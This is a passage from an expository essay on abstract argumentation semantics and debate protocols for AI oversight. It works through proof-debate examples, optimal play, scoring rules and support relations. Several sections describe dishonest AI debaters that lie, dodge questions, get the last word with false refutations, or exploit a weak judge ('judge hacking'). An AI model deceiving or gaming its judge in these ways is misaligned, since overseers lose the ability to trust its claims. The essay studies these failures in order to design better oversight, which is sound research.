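An adjudicator can also use the game to justify the verdict. Bowers and colleagues explain the value of a position by the moves that determine it, leaving out blunders. In the original debate, $r$ is out because of $c$, $d$ and $e$. The explanation can omit the dispute about the lemma, because one successful objection is enough to explain a rejection. If the proponent had won, the explanation would have to include both lines, since $r$ is in only if every objection on record fails.

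The solution also shows how long the loser can delay defeat. If the opponent plays for the quickest win and the proponent for the slowest loss, the game from $r$ takes three moves. The scheme for checking verdicts assigned $r$ the number 4, one more than the number of moves, and the same difference holds for every argument in the debate. *Winning by Numbers*, by Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher, establishes the general correspondence between these numbers and the length of optimal play.

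### Later semantics, and one that disagrees

Many semantics that researchers proposed after 1995 differ from the classical four only on graphs with cycles. According to Baroni and colleagues, three of them give the same result on every finite graph without cycles:

- Semi-stable semantics minimises the set of undecided arguments, and here that set is empty.
- Ideal semantics takes the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. There is only one preferred extension here, so the ideal extension is the same set.
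- CF2 semantics works through groups of mutually reachable arguments one at a time. Without cycles, each group contains a single argument, which is accepted unless an accepted argument attacks it.

Stage semantics agrees as well, since it coincides with stable semantics whenever a stable extension exists.

Naive semantics does not agree, even on the smallest possible dispute. If an objection attacks a claim and nobody answers it, every semantics above accepts the objection and rejects the claim. Naive semantics ignores which of the two attacks the other, so it allows either the objection or the claim. The original proof debate has five naive extensions:

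$$\{r,b,d\},\quad \{r,b,e\},\quad \{b,c,e\},\quad \{a,c,e\},\quad \{a,d\}.$$

Of the five naive extensions, only $\{b,c,e\}$ is also an extension under the other semantics. Two of the five contain the root claim, and no argument belongs to all five, so naive semantics with skeptical acceptance would accept nothing, not even $b$, which nobody challenged.

### One leaf can change the winner

The verdict on a finite debate tree depends on which attacks the adjudicator has drawn and which replies the debaters have made, but not on which of the classical semantics the adjudicator uses. A *leaf* is an argument that nothing attacks, such as $b$ or $e$ in the original debate. Let $f$ again attack $e$, but without the arrow from $d$ to $e$, and let $g$ be an attack on $b$: "The theorem as stated also covers $n=1$."

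| Change to the original debate | Arguments in | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| none | $b,c,e$ | opponent |
| delete $e$ | $r,b,d$ | proponent |
| delete $b$ | $a,c,e$ | opponent |
| add $f$ | $r,b,d,f$ | proponent |
| add $g$ | $a,c,e,g$ | opponent |
| add $f$ and $g$ | $a,d,f,g$ | opponent |

If a new leaf attacks an argument that was in, that argument always becomes out. Labels then reverse one by one toward the root until the change reaches an argument that another accepted objection keeps out. When $f$ attacks $e$, the labels of $e$, $d$ and $c$ reverse, and $r$ becomes in because no other accepted objection to it remains. When $g$ attacks $b$, $a$ becomes in, but $r$ doesn't change because $c$ already makes it out. If the proponent has already added $f$, however, $g$ changes $r$ from in to out and decides the debate. An adjudicator therefore cannot judge the importance of a reply from its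 own line alone.

Agreement among the classical semantics is not evidence that the record is complete or that the arrows are right. Under all of them, the opponent wins if $f$ is true but the proponent never says it, and the proponent wins if the adjudicator leaves out the arrow from $c$ to $r$.

When the graph has a cycle, the winner can depend on which attack is suspended. *AF-XRAY* (Xia, 2025) presents a tool for legal arguments that finds sets of attacks that, when temporarily suspended, make an undecided outcome decided. In the altered proof debate, suspending the attack from $d$ on $e$ restores the original tree, and the opponent wins. Suspending the attack from $e$ on $d$ also removes the cycle, but the proponent wins.

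## The rule that the last unrefuted claim wins

In the token game, a player who cannot move loses, so whoever moved last wins. The *last-unrefuted rule* applies this to debate, so the debater who made the last unrefuted claim wins. An adjudicator can apply the rule without drawing a graph, because it depends only on who spoke last.

The rule is an idealisation, because published protocols leave the verdict to a judge, who may reject the last claim even if nobody answered it. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge is a language model that votes. *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) notes that debate training updates the debaters but not the judge, so strong debaters may learn to exploit a weak judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate improved on consultancy,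 in which a single AI argues its case to the judge, only when the judge was capable enough.

Two protocols nevertheless come close to the rule, because both make the verdict depend on the end of a single line of debate.

### Resignation in the 2018 protocol

Irving and colleagues let a debate continue until one agent resigns, which it does when it believes no further statement would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence does not end the debate. In the vacation example, the judge may think after Bob's first statement that Bali is obviously right, having forgotten about the passport. After Alice mentions the passport, the judge may favour Alaska, not knowing about the expedited service. Stopping at either point would give the win to whoever had just spoken.

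If both agents predict the judge well, the last speaker wins, as under the last-unrefuted rule. The judge's decision and the rule can still differ, because an agent may resign when it expects the judge not to follow a correct refutation, or continue with a false refutation that it expects the judge to believe.

Agents may not switch arguments, so each reply must also address the claim before it. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob answers with Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska.

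Another convention is that an agent needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, however many the opponent made, but competitive debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues need the convention so that the agents can reduce a large tree of arguments to one line through the most contentious points. They warn that human judges may find it unintuitive. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

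The convention also fits badly with a case built from many pieces of weak evidence, where losing one piece changes little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated that confidence.

### Conceding or challenging an objection

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe experiments at OpenAI in which people debated physics puzzles in front of a judge. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of the argument. The team therefore divided the debate into rounds:

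1. Each debater supports a position with two to four short claims.
2. Each debater may object to parts of the other's argument.
3. The debater who receives an objection concedes or challenges it. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
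5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge decides the final round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

In the worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater says 8. They then disagree about whether there are 5 or 4 primes up to 10, and finally about whether there are 2 or 1 between 5 and 10. The judge needs to decide only the last question, and 7 is the only prime in that range.

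The dishonest debater could have exploited the ambiguity of the word "between", which may or may not include 5. To prevent this, the protocol allows *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent taken from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what was said later, so it can't adapt its answer. In the example, the copy says that "between" means greater than 5 and at most 10, which makes the claim of two primes false. A different definition would have left a gap or an overlap between the intervals, and the honest debater could have objected to that instead.

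Barnes and colleagues had not settled who should choose the objection to pursue when several remain. To be conservative, they let the dishonest debater choose. In the proof debate, suppose the opponent raises both $a$, about the lemma, and $c$, about the division, and the proponent challenges both. If the proponent may choose, it will pick $a$, answer it with $b$ and win the whole debate, and the sound objection $c$ is never examined. An opponent who foresees this raises only $c$, so under these rules adding a weak objection can hurt the debater who raises it.

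### Why perfect play gives the same winner

Take a finite debate tree that contains every claim the debaters could make. The proponent opens with the root claim $r$. The debaters then alternate, and each must either attack the latest claim or resign. A debater with no attack available has to resign, and whoever made the last claim wins. The result to prove is

$$r \text{ is in} \iff \text{the proponent can force a win under the last-unrefuted rule.}$$

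We prove a slightly more general claim. Suppose a debater has just played $x$, which can be any argument in the tree. That debater can force a win if $x$ is in, and the other debater can if $x$ is out.

The proof is by induction on the height of $x$, the length of the longest chain of attacks that leads to it. At height 0, nothing attacks $x$, so $x$ is in. The other debater has to resign, and the debater who played $x$ wins.

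Now let $x$ have a greater height, and suppose the statement holds for all arguments of smaller height, which include every attacker of $x$.

- If $x$ is in, all its attackers are out. Whichever attacker $y$ the other debater plays, the statement for $y$ says that the debater who did not play $y$ can force a win. That is the debater who played $x$. Resigning would not help the other debater either.
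- If $x$ is out, at least one attacker $y$ is in. The other debater plays $y$ and can then force a win.

Applying this to $r$ gives the result, since a finite debate tree has only one complete labelling and every argument in it is either in or out. The proof also yields a strategy, which is to always answer with a claim that is in. Only the debater in the winning position needs to play perfectly, because the other debater's mistakes don't change who wins.

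The rule agrees with the labelling of a completed line even if the debaters played badly. Let the line be $x_0,x_1,\ldots,x_n$, where $x_0$ is the root claim and each later claim attacks the one before. Nothing attacks $x_n$, so it is in, $x_{n-1}$ is out, $x_{n-2}$ is in, and so on back to $x_0$. The root claim is therefore in exactly when $n$ is even. The proponent made the even-numbered claims, so the root claim is in exactly when the proponent spoke last.

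When a record has several lines, the last-unrefuted rule can disagree with the labels, because its winner depends on the order in which the debaters discussed the lines. The proof debate in the order $r,a,b,c,d,e$ ends with the opponent's claim $e$, so the opponent wins. If the debaters had discussed the division first, the order would be $r,c,d,e,a,b$, and the proponent would win with the last claim, $b$. No one has refuted $b$ or $e$. The attacks and labels are the same in both transcripts, and $r$ is out. An adjudicator should therefore apply the rule only to a single line.

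### An opponent who picks the wrong objection

In the proof debate, the opponent makes a mistake in the token game by opening with $a$. The proponent then wins under the last-unrefuted rule, although the opponent wins on the full tree.

| First objection | Recorded line | Last speaker | Winner of the line | Winner of the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | $r,c,d,e$ | opponent | opponent | opponent |
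| $a$ | $r,a,b$ | proponent | proponent | opponent |

If the opponent begins with $a$ and the proponent replies with $b$, the opponent cannot go back to $c$, because $c$ doesn't attack $b$. If the opponent chooses between $a$ and $c$ by tossing a coin, the proponent wins half of the debates about a proof that the full tree rejects.

A more sophisticated semantics would not correct the verdict on $r,a,b$, because the recorded line has only one complete labelling, in which $b$ is in, $a$ is out and $r$ is in. The record lacks the objection that would have decided the case.

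When the root claim is in, the proponent rather than the opponent has to choose correctly. Every objection fails in the full tree, so the opponent has no winning objection to miss, but the proponent must find a working reply at every turn until the line ends.

### The cost of a missed refutation

Suppose the debater in the winning position must find five refutations in a row. At each turn, the debater finds one with probability 0.95, independently of the other turns, and a single failure loses the debate. The chance of success is

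$$0.95^5\approx 0.77.$$

A debater who is right and almost always finds the answer still loses nearly one in four debates that require five refutations. With 14 refutations, the chance of winning drops below one half. To win 95% of the debates that require five, the debater would need to find each refutation with a probability of about 0.99. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because an opponent who also makes mistakes may fail to take advantage of a missed refutation.

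Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that agents close to optimal play will still try to be honest and will only overlook some arguments, but they call this hope far from a solid argument. They also propose checking whether a debate has gone on long enough by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If each new statement still swings that opinion to the other side at the end of the debate, the method is not working. This check is useless with the last-unrefuted rule because every refutation reverses the provisional winner by definition, so only a resignation suggests that the debate has reached its natural end.

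Longer debates may still help when a judge gives the verdict. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) reports experiments on coding, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker models as judges. In some settings, selecting the answers that a judge scored highest over-fitted to that judge, and more rounds of debate reduced the over-fitting. This doesn't contradict the calculation, because a judge can overlook one missing reply, whereas under the last-unrefuted rule one missing reply decides the debate.

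### Replying to get the last word

So far, the debater in the losing position eventually runs out of replies. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski considers what happens if that debater can always find another reply that sounds convincing. He calls an explanation of what is wrong with a proposal a *defeater*, and he assumes that every bad argument has one, including a bad defeater. But the judge may not recognise a bad defeater until somebody explains the flaw, and a debater who should concede can reply again in the meantime. The apparent winner may then change with every statement, in which case whoever speaks last wins.

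Irving and colleagues anticipated a related incentive. When only winning or losing counts, an agent that thinks it is behind has reason to risk a subtle but sound argument, or a lie, much as a Go player who is behind might start a large fight. They suggest that the judge could instead award scores between −1 and 1, which would discourage risky statements that lower the expected score.

Demski proposed scoring a debate one statement at a time. A debater earns 1 point for a reply that seems to refute the previous statement decisively, and whoever made that statement loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing reply earns nothing. The debate may end at random after each turn.

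In his example, a person asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work. This convinces the judge, so the second AI gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first AI then replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first AI gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second AI then concedes, and each finishes with −1.

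To see why the penalty is 2, suppose a debater who should concede makes a false but convincing reply. It earns 1 point. The debate ends immediately with probability $p$. Otherwise the opponent refutes the reply, and the debater loses $L$ points. The expected gain is

$$1-(1-p)L.$$

With $L=1$, this equals $p$, so lying is always slightly better than conceding. With $L=2$, it equals $2p-1$, so conceding is better whenever $p$ is below one half. Because the score is cumulative, telling one lie gives a debater no extra reason to tell another. The game is no longer zero-sum, because each successful refutation lowers one debater's score by more than it raises the other's.

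Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the larger penalty can also deter an honest debater from refuting a lie. Suppose the first debater lies. The second could earn 1 point with a true refutation but would then lose 2 if the first debater convinced the judge with a second lie. If the chance of that is above one half, the second debater does better to concede, which leaves the first lie unrefuted. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

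Shah also defended zero-sum scoring, arguing that a losing debater does not necessarily win by continuing to talk. If some honest claims have no convincing refutation, and the debate is long enough to reach one, the honest debater gets the last word and honesty is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing alone. If every claim has a convincing refutation, Shah claimed that no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions can make honesty the unique equilibrium. Because the debaters see only that any statement can be answered, whether it is true or false, every honest strategy should have an equally good alternative that is sometimes dishonest. He expected that play would settle into a pattern where either the first debater says something and the second concedes, or they refute each other until the debate stops.

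The second pattern resembles the endless exchange of demands and justifications, where the turn limit alone determines the winner.

Demski conceded that his scoring helps only under odd assumptions, and that debate looks doomed under those assumptions anyway. He added a note to the post saying that he had given little argument for abandoning zero-sum scoring. He thought it safer to suppose that every claim has a convincing refutation and that false refutations are harder to find, whereas Shah had assumed that some honest claims have no convincing refutation. Demski admitted that an argument about training based on this difference in difficulty would rest on assumptions that are hard to be confident in. Shah found this analysis sensible and agreed that one could use the difference to argue that debate will produce honest debaters in practice.

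Shah had argued that Demski's assumptions imply a weak form of the *factored cognition* hypothesis, which says that every question with a correct answer has a tree of subquestions in which a person can verify each step. Demski gave a counterexample, the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before he met Socrates. "Fish" might be true, but no argument available today could establish it. Shah accepted that the implication fails. Demski's assumption is about refuting bad arguments, and it doesn't guarantee that a true answer has a good argument for it.

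The exchange also showed that the equivalence proof depends on each reply attacking the claim just made. In another example from Demski, one debater breaks $2+2=4$ into three easy sums. The other disputes none of them, but presents a separate argument that $2+2=5$ and asks the first debater to find the mistake in it. If the debate then follows the second argument, the judge never examines the three sums. Shah preferred the rules of Barnes and colleagues, under which each debater must address the other's argument. Demski pointed out that those rules let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue. Shah suggested exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

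### One line or the whole graph

A single line takes much less work to produce than a full tree. If every claim has three attackers, down to eight levels below the root, a line contains 9 claims and the full tree 9,841. But an adjudicator needs only 241 claims to establish that the root claim is in: the root, all objections to each of the proponent's included claims, and one successful reply to each objection. Labelling the claims is easy, and most of the work is in getting the debaters to make them and the judge to check the attacks.

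The two methods also respond differently to missed replies. Consider a proof to which the opponent can raise 20 objections. If the proponent finds a reply to an objection, that exchange ends. In the first case, the proof is sound, so every objection has a reply, and the proponent finds each with probability 0.95. In the second, the proof is flawed, so one objection has no reply, and the proponent can answer the other 19. When the debate follows a single line, the opponent picks one objection at random.

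| Chance that the proof loses | One line | Whole graph |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proof, some replies missed | 5% | 64% |
| Flawed proof, one unanswerable objection | 5% | 100% |

Judging the whole graph always exposes the flaw, but it also rejects a sound proof whenever the proponent misses even one of 20 replies. Judging one random line rarely exposes the flaw or rejects a sound proof. If the opponent knew which objection the proponent could not answer, both rates would rise to those for the whole graph. The advantage of a full record therefore depends on whether the opponent is more likely to overlook the best objection than the proponent is to overlook a reply.

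A judge who sees one line must assume something about the claims that nobody pursued. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so the judge may take any claim both debaters agree on as true. If the debate ends because no challenged objection remains, the judge should also assume that debating any conceded objection would more likely than not have led the judge to accept it, and that no obvious valid objections are missing. They argue that the assumption of honesty doesn't have to be true in every debate, because if judges who make it prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy, honesty is the best strategy. They add that assuming honesty may be poor guidance during training, when both debaters may be lying and the judge should reward the one who lies less.

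Demski wanted to let judges follow their honest opinion throughout training instead of having to pretend that a debater is honest. Barnes replied that if judges didn't trust the unexamined claims, a large question would need an enormous number of debates. Demski limited his proposal to problems whose answers have a short explanation, such as planning a delivery route, where the judge can add up the route's length.

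An adjudicator who labels the whole graph doesn't have to guess why a debater left an objection unchallenged, but must still assume that the record contains the relevant claims and that the attacks are right. When the debate follows a single line of argument, the judge does have to guess, and this is hard even for the protocol's designers. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that their own instruction about concessions was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning the debate gains by raising any objection that offers a better chance. The honest debater will challenge the objection only if the chance of winning that dispute exceeds the chance of winning after conceding it. A concession may therefore reflect the state of the debate more than the merit of the objection. How much the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, which depends on what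 they expect the judge to infer.

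## Support and claims that rest on several subclaims

Debaters spend much of their time giving reasons, and an attack graph has no arrow for a reason. In the proof debate, objection $a$ concerns Lemma 2 and objection $c$ concerns step 5, yet both arrows point at the root claim $r$, "The proof is correct." Whoever drew them assumed that a proof fails if any part of it fails. To make that assumption visible, give the proponent two subclaims in support of $r$:

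- $s_1$: "Lemma 2 holds in every case the proof uses."
- $s_2$: "The remaining steps derive the theorem from Lemma 2."

Now $a$ attacks $s_1$ and $c$ attacks $s_2$, while $b$ still attacks $a$, $d$ attacks $c$ and $e$ attacks $d$. The grounded procedure accepts $b$ and $e$, which nothing attacks. Accepting $b$ puts $a$ out, so $s_1$ is in. Accepting $e$ puts $d$ out, so $c$ is in and $s_2$ is out. The proponent keeps one subclaim and loses the other, and the five attacks alone don't determine whether $r$ is accepted.

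### Linked and convergent support

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from argumentation theory to describe how premises support a conclusion. Premises are *linked* if they justify the conclusion jointly and *convergent* if each is an independent reason for it. In the clearest cases, a claim needs all its subclaims to hold if its support is linked, but only one if its support is convergent.

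A proof needs all its steps, so $s_1$ and $s_2$ are linked, and when the objection $c$ removes $s_2$, $r$ is no longer accepted. The same arrows could also describe a case where $r$ is "The theorem is true" and $s_1$ and $s_2$ each describe a complete proof of it. In that case $c$ still removes $s_2$, but $s_1$ is enough to support $r$, so $r$ is still accepted.

The difference grows with the number of subclaims. If a claim has four, and each independently survives the opponent's objections with probability 0.9, then

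$$P(\text{all survive})=0.9^4\approx 0.656,\qquad P(\text{at least one survives})=1-0.1^4=0.9999.$$

Independence matters a great deal. If all four subclaims rely on the same measurement and stand or fall with it, both probabilities are 0.9.

Subclaim $s_2$ states that the theorem follows from Lemma 2. Without it, an opponent who accepts the lemma but denies that the theorem follows could attack only $r$. Pirozelli and colleagues call such an objection an *undercut*. Their example is an argument that concludes from a wet lawn that it rained. An opponent who replies that the sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet but denies that this shows it rained.

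### When refuting one argument is enough

Irving and colleagues in effect treat every case as linked, since an agent wins by refuting any one of its opponent's arguments. Barnes and colleagues also decide the debate on one disputed claim, even though their debaters support a position with two to four claims.

A larger dispute about counting primes shows how much work the rule saves. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{20}$, about a million, and gives a count for each half of the range. Bob names a half whose count is wrong, and Alice splits that half the same way. After 20 halvings, a single number remains. If Bob had to answer every count, the number of ranges under discussion would double each round until the debate covered every number in the original range. Irving and colleagues think many long arguments can be shortened in the same way, by having a debater state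 the conclusion of the first half and then continuing the debate with only one of the halves.

Under this rule, the winner depends on the arguments the debaters give, so a debater can lose with a correct answer. If Alice's two counts are both wrong but the errors cancel, her total is right and she still loses. Irving and colleagues accept such outcomes. They suggest telling the judge to punish misleading statements that the other agent exposes, even if the result then fails to answer the original question.

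The rule gives worse results for convergent support. A debater who offers four reasons, each sufficient on its own and each with a 0.9 chance of surviving, loses about one debate in three if the opponent can attack any of them. Offering only one would reduce the losses to one in ten. The rule thus discourages debaters from padding, but also from mentioning good independent evidence.

A debate that follows a single line of argument could handle both linked and convergent support if the right debater chose which subclaim to discuss. The opponent should choose when support is linked, because one false subclaim refutes the claim, and the proponent should choose when support is convergent, because one true subclaim establishes it. In quantifier notation, a linked claim begins with "for all subclaims" and a convergent one with "there exists a subclaim".

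A claim supported by many weak pieces of evidence fits neither pattern. Suppose a judge starts at even odds, and four independent observations each favour $r$ by three to one. Together they favour it by $3^4=81$ to one, a probability of 98.8%. Any three give 27 to one, or 96.4%, and any two give nine to one, or 90%. A judge who requires 95% should therefore accept $r$ if at least three observations survive. If each survives independently with probability 0.9, this happens with probability 0.948.

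Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point. A proponent who claims only three-to-one odds for an observation then loses nothing when the opponent shows that the observation is inconclusive. But people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and Irving and colleagues would want experiments before relying on such debates.

### Translating support into attacks

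Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex added support arrows to Dung's graph of attacks. Their *bipolar argumentation framework* is a triple $(A,R,S)$, where $A$ is a set of arguments, $R\subseteq A\times A$ contains the attacks and $S\subseteq A\times A$ contains the supports. Yu and colleagues explain that a common way to evaluate such a graph is to replace the supports with extra attacks and then apply one of Dung's semantics. The choice of extra attacks depends on what support means.

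Boella and colleagues proposed *deductive support*, in which $x$ supporting $y$ means that accepting $x$ requires accepting $y$. Nouioua and Risch proposed *necessary support*, in which it means that accepting $y$ requires accepting $x$. Each definition produces two kinds of indirect attack.

| Reading of "$x$ supports $y$" | Attack on record | Added attack | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| deductive | $y$ attacks $z$ | $x$ attacks $z$ | supported attack |
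| deductive | $z$ attacks $y$ | $z$ attacks $x$ | mediated attack |
| necessary | $z$ attacks $x$ | $z$ attacks $y$ | secondary attack |
| necessary | $x$ attacks $z$ | $y$ attacks $z$ | extended attack |

Every row follows from the meaning of the support. In the secondary attack, for example, accepting $z$ excludes $x$, and nobody can accept $y$ without $x$. Reversing every support arrow turns either reading into the other.

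We can apply both to the proof debate with its two subclaims. Under the necessary reading, the attack from $a$ on $s_1$ creates a secondary attack from $a$ on $r$, and the attack from $c$ on $s_2$ creates one from $c$ on $r$. These secondary attacks are the same two arrows as in the original record. Since $c$ is in, $r$ is out and the opponent wins.

Under the deductive reading, an attack on a supporter doesn't carry over to the supported claim. The translation would add a mediated attack only if something attacked $r$, and a supported attack only if $r$ attacked something. Neither happens in the record, so the translation adds no attacks. Since nothing attacks $r$, it is in and the proponent wins, on the same eight arguments, five attacks and two supports.

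Deductive support is not the same as convergent support. Suppose the opponent adds $g$, "The theorem as stated also covers $n=1$", which attacks $b$. Now $a$ is in, and both $s_1$ and $s_2$ are out. A convergent claim should be out when all its supporters are out, but $r$ remains in because it has no attacker and the translated graph accepts every unattacked argument.

Oren and Norman's evidential systems require a chain of support that begins at a special argument $\eta$. *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2014) gives their definition, in which sets of arguments can support a claim. Support for a claim $r$ is linked if the single set $\{s_1,s_2\}$ supports it, and convergent if $\{s_1\}$ and $\{s_2\}$ each support it.

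Which reading of support applies can depend on the substance of the case. Yu and colleagues discuss a custody case in which a child's wish to live with her mother supports the claim that doing so is in her best interest. The law obliges the judge to consider the wish. If that obligation makes the support deductive, a judge who accepts the wish must also accept the claim about her interest. The father's wealth supports the claim that the child should live with him, but Yu and colleagues assume that this support is not deductive. *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) likewise concludes that there is no "absolute" way to decide which indirect attacks to add.

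Some methods leave the attacks unchanged and use support to choose among extensions. Yu and colleagues describe one that selects the extension whose members support one another most often. In the altered proof debate, where $d$ and $e$ attack each other, the preferred extensions are $\{r,b,d\}$ and $\{b,c,e\}$. If the adjudicator records $b$ as a support for $r$, the method selects $\{r,b,d\}$ and the proponent wins. A debater could exploit this method by adding reasons that nobody bothers to dispute.

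### Objections that work only together

Objections can have several parts too. The charge of circularity, $e$, says only "Step 4 relies on step 5." That is harmless unless step 5 also relies on step 4. Replace $e$ with two arguments:

- $e_1$: "Step 4 relies on step 5."
- $e_2$: "Step 5 relies on step 4."

Together $e_1$ and $e_2$ refute $d$, the claim that step 4 rescues step 5, but neither does so alone. Suppose the proponent now plays $f$, "The proof of step 4 never uses step 5", which attacks $e_1$. If the graph has separate arrows from $e_1$ and $e_2$ to $d$, then $e_2$ is still in, so $d$ is out and $c$ is in. The proponent loses because of $e_2$, which is true but does not refute $d$ without $e_1$.

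Nielsen and Parsons, in *A generalization of Dung’s Abstract Framework for Argumentation*, argue that any truly abstract framework must allow joint attacks. In their framework, the attack relation connects non-empty sets of arguments to single arguments:

$$Att\subseteq(2^A\setminus\{\emptyset\})\times A.$$

Under the changed labelling conditions, an argument is out if and only if all members of at least one attacking set are in, and it is in if and only if every attacking set has a member that is out. With the single attack $(\{e_1,e_2\},d)$, the reply $f$ makes $e_1$ out, so $d$ is in, $c$ is out and $r$ is in. To avoid redundant attacks, *On the Equivalence between Logic Programming and SETAF* (2024) adds the condition that if a set attacks an argument, no larger set containing it may also attack that argument.

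Joint attacks can also express convergent support without any support arrows. If $r$ needs both subclaims, their objections $a$ and $c$ attack it separately. If either subclaim is enough, the set $\{a,c\}$ attacks $r$ jointly, so $r$ falls only when both objections stand. The number of joint attacks grows quickly when subclaims have several objections each. With four subclaims, any one of which is enough, and three objections to each, the adjudicator needs one joint attack for every way of picking one objection per subclaim, which makes $3^4=81$. Linked support, where $r$ needs all four subclaims, would need only 12 ordinary attacks.

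Dung's original graphs can simulate a joint attack with extra arguments. Let $e_1$ attack a new argument $e_1'$, let $e_2$ attack $e_2'$, let both new arguments attack $k$, and let $k$ attack $d$. Then $k$ is in exactly when $e_1$ and $e_2$ are both in. Caminada and Vesic defend such constructions, arguing that the added arguments have an intuitive interpretation. Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues (2017), in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, object that extra nodes often mean nothing in the application. In the proof debate, $k$ naturally means "Steps 4 and 5 rely on each other." But $e_2'$ would have to mean something like "Step 5 does not rely on step 4", which neither debater claimed.

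### A condition for each claim

In *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks*, Brewka and Woltran (2010) no longer give arrows a fixed meaning. An *abstract dialectical framework* is a triple $(S,L,C)$ of statements, links between them, and one *acceptance condition* for each statement. The condition $C_s$ takes the set of accepted *parents* of $s$, the statements with a link to it, and returns "in" or "out". Adjudicators can write $C_s$ as a logical formula. For an argument in Dung's graph with attackers $x_1,\ldots,x_n$, the formula is $\neg x_1\wedge\cdots\wedge\neg x_n$. For a joint attack by $x$ and $y$, it is $\neg x\vee\neg y$.

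Suppose the adjudicator of the proof debate keeps both subclaims but aims $c$ at the proof as a whole, as in the original record. The conditions are

$$\begin{aligned}
&b:\top,\quad e:\top,\quad s_2:\top,\quad a:\neg b,\quad d:\neg e,\\
&c:\neg d,\quad s_1:\neg a,\quad r:s_1\wedge s_2\wedge\neg c,
\end{aligned}$$

where $\top$ means "always accept". The root claim has three parents and therefore eight possible sets of accepted parents. Only $\{s_1,s_2\}$ makes it in.

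Evaluating the record starts with accepting $b$, $e$ and $s_2$. Then $a$ and $d$ are out, so $s_1$ and $c$ are in. Both supporters of $r$ are in, but the condition for $r$ also requires $c$ to be out, so $r$ is out. Adding the replies $f$ (against $e$) and $g$ (against $b$) tests the other parts of the formula.

| Record | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $c$ | $s_1\wedge s_2\wedge\neg c$ | $(s_1\vee s_2)\wedge\neg c$ |
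|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without $f$ and $g$ | in | in | in | out | out |
| with $f$ | in | in | out | in | in |
| with $f$ and $g$ | out | in | out | out | in |

The last row again separates linked from convergent support, but here a convergent claim falls if it loses all its supporters. Formulas can also express the four weak observations, by requiring at least three of them. Brewka and colleagues list conditions under which support outweighs an accepted attack, such as having more accepted supporters than attackers. If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $c$ are all in, $r$ is accepted under that condition but rejected under both formulas in the table.

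Brewka and Woltran generalise the grounded procedure by labelling a statement only if every way of settling its undecided parents gives it the same label. If $s_1$ is in, $c$ is out and $s_2$ is undecided, then $r$ stays undecided under the linked condition but is in under the convergent condition.

Support also introduces a problem that attacks don't have. Let $t_4$ be "Step 4 is valid" and $t_5$ be "Step 5 is valid", and suppose that each depends only on the other. Their conditions are $t_4: t_5$ and $t_5: t_4$. Rejecting both satisfies the conditions, but so does accepting both, which is the circular reasoning described in $e$. The generalised grounded procedure leaves both undecided. Brewka and Woltran define their stable semantics to exclude statements whose only support is a cycle of this kind. This definition requires every link to be either supporting or attacking. A link is supporting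 if accepting the parent never turns "in" into "out", and attacking if it never turns "out" into "in". Some links are neither. For example, if a statement requires exactly one of two parents to be accepted, accepting one parent helps or hurts the statement depending on whether the other is accepted.

### Mislabelled support in extracted graphs

A language model that extracts a graph from a transcript can wrongly record a reply to an objection as a reason for the claim. In the original proof debate with $f$ added, the proponent wins. The reply $b$, "The theorem assumes $n$ is at least 2", attacks $a$, but it also sounds like a point in favour of the proof. If the model records $b$ only as support for $r$, nothing attacks $a$, so $a$ is in, $r$ is out, and the opponent wins. Neither deductive nor necessary support would fix this, because both can derive new attacks only from existing attacks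 involving $b$ or $r$, and none of the new attacks would be on $a$.

The same kind of error has large effects when arguments have numerical strengths. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, extract supports and attacks from debates and compute a final strength for each claim. Their example begins with the claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions, which has an initial strength of $\tau=0.7$. An argument about higher costs attacks it with strength 0.6, and an argument about investing the revenue in renewable energy supports it with strength 0.8. Let $\alpha$ be the total strength of the supporters minus that of the attackers, and let $E=\alpha^2/(1+\alpha^2)$. The final strength is

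$$\rho=\begin{cases}(1-E)\,\tau & \text{if }\alpha\le 0,\\ E+(1-E)\,\tau & \text{if }\alpha>0.\end{cases}$$

The extracted labels give $\alpha=0.2$ and a final strength of 0.71. Changing the label of one link changes the result considerably:

| Link from the renewable-energy argument | $\alpha$ | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| support | 0.2 | 0.71 |
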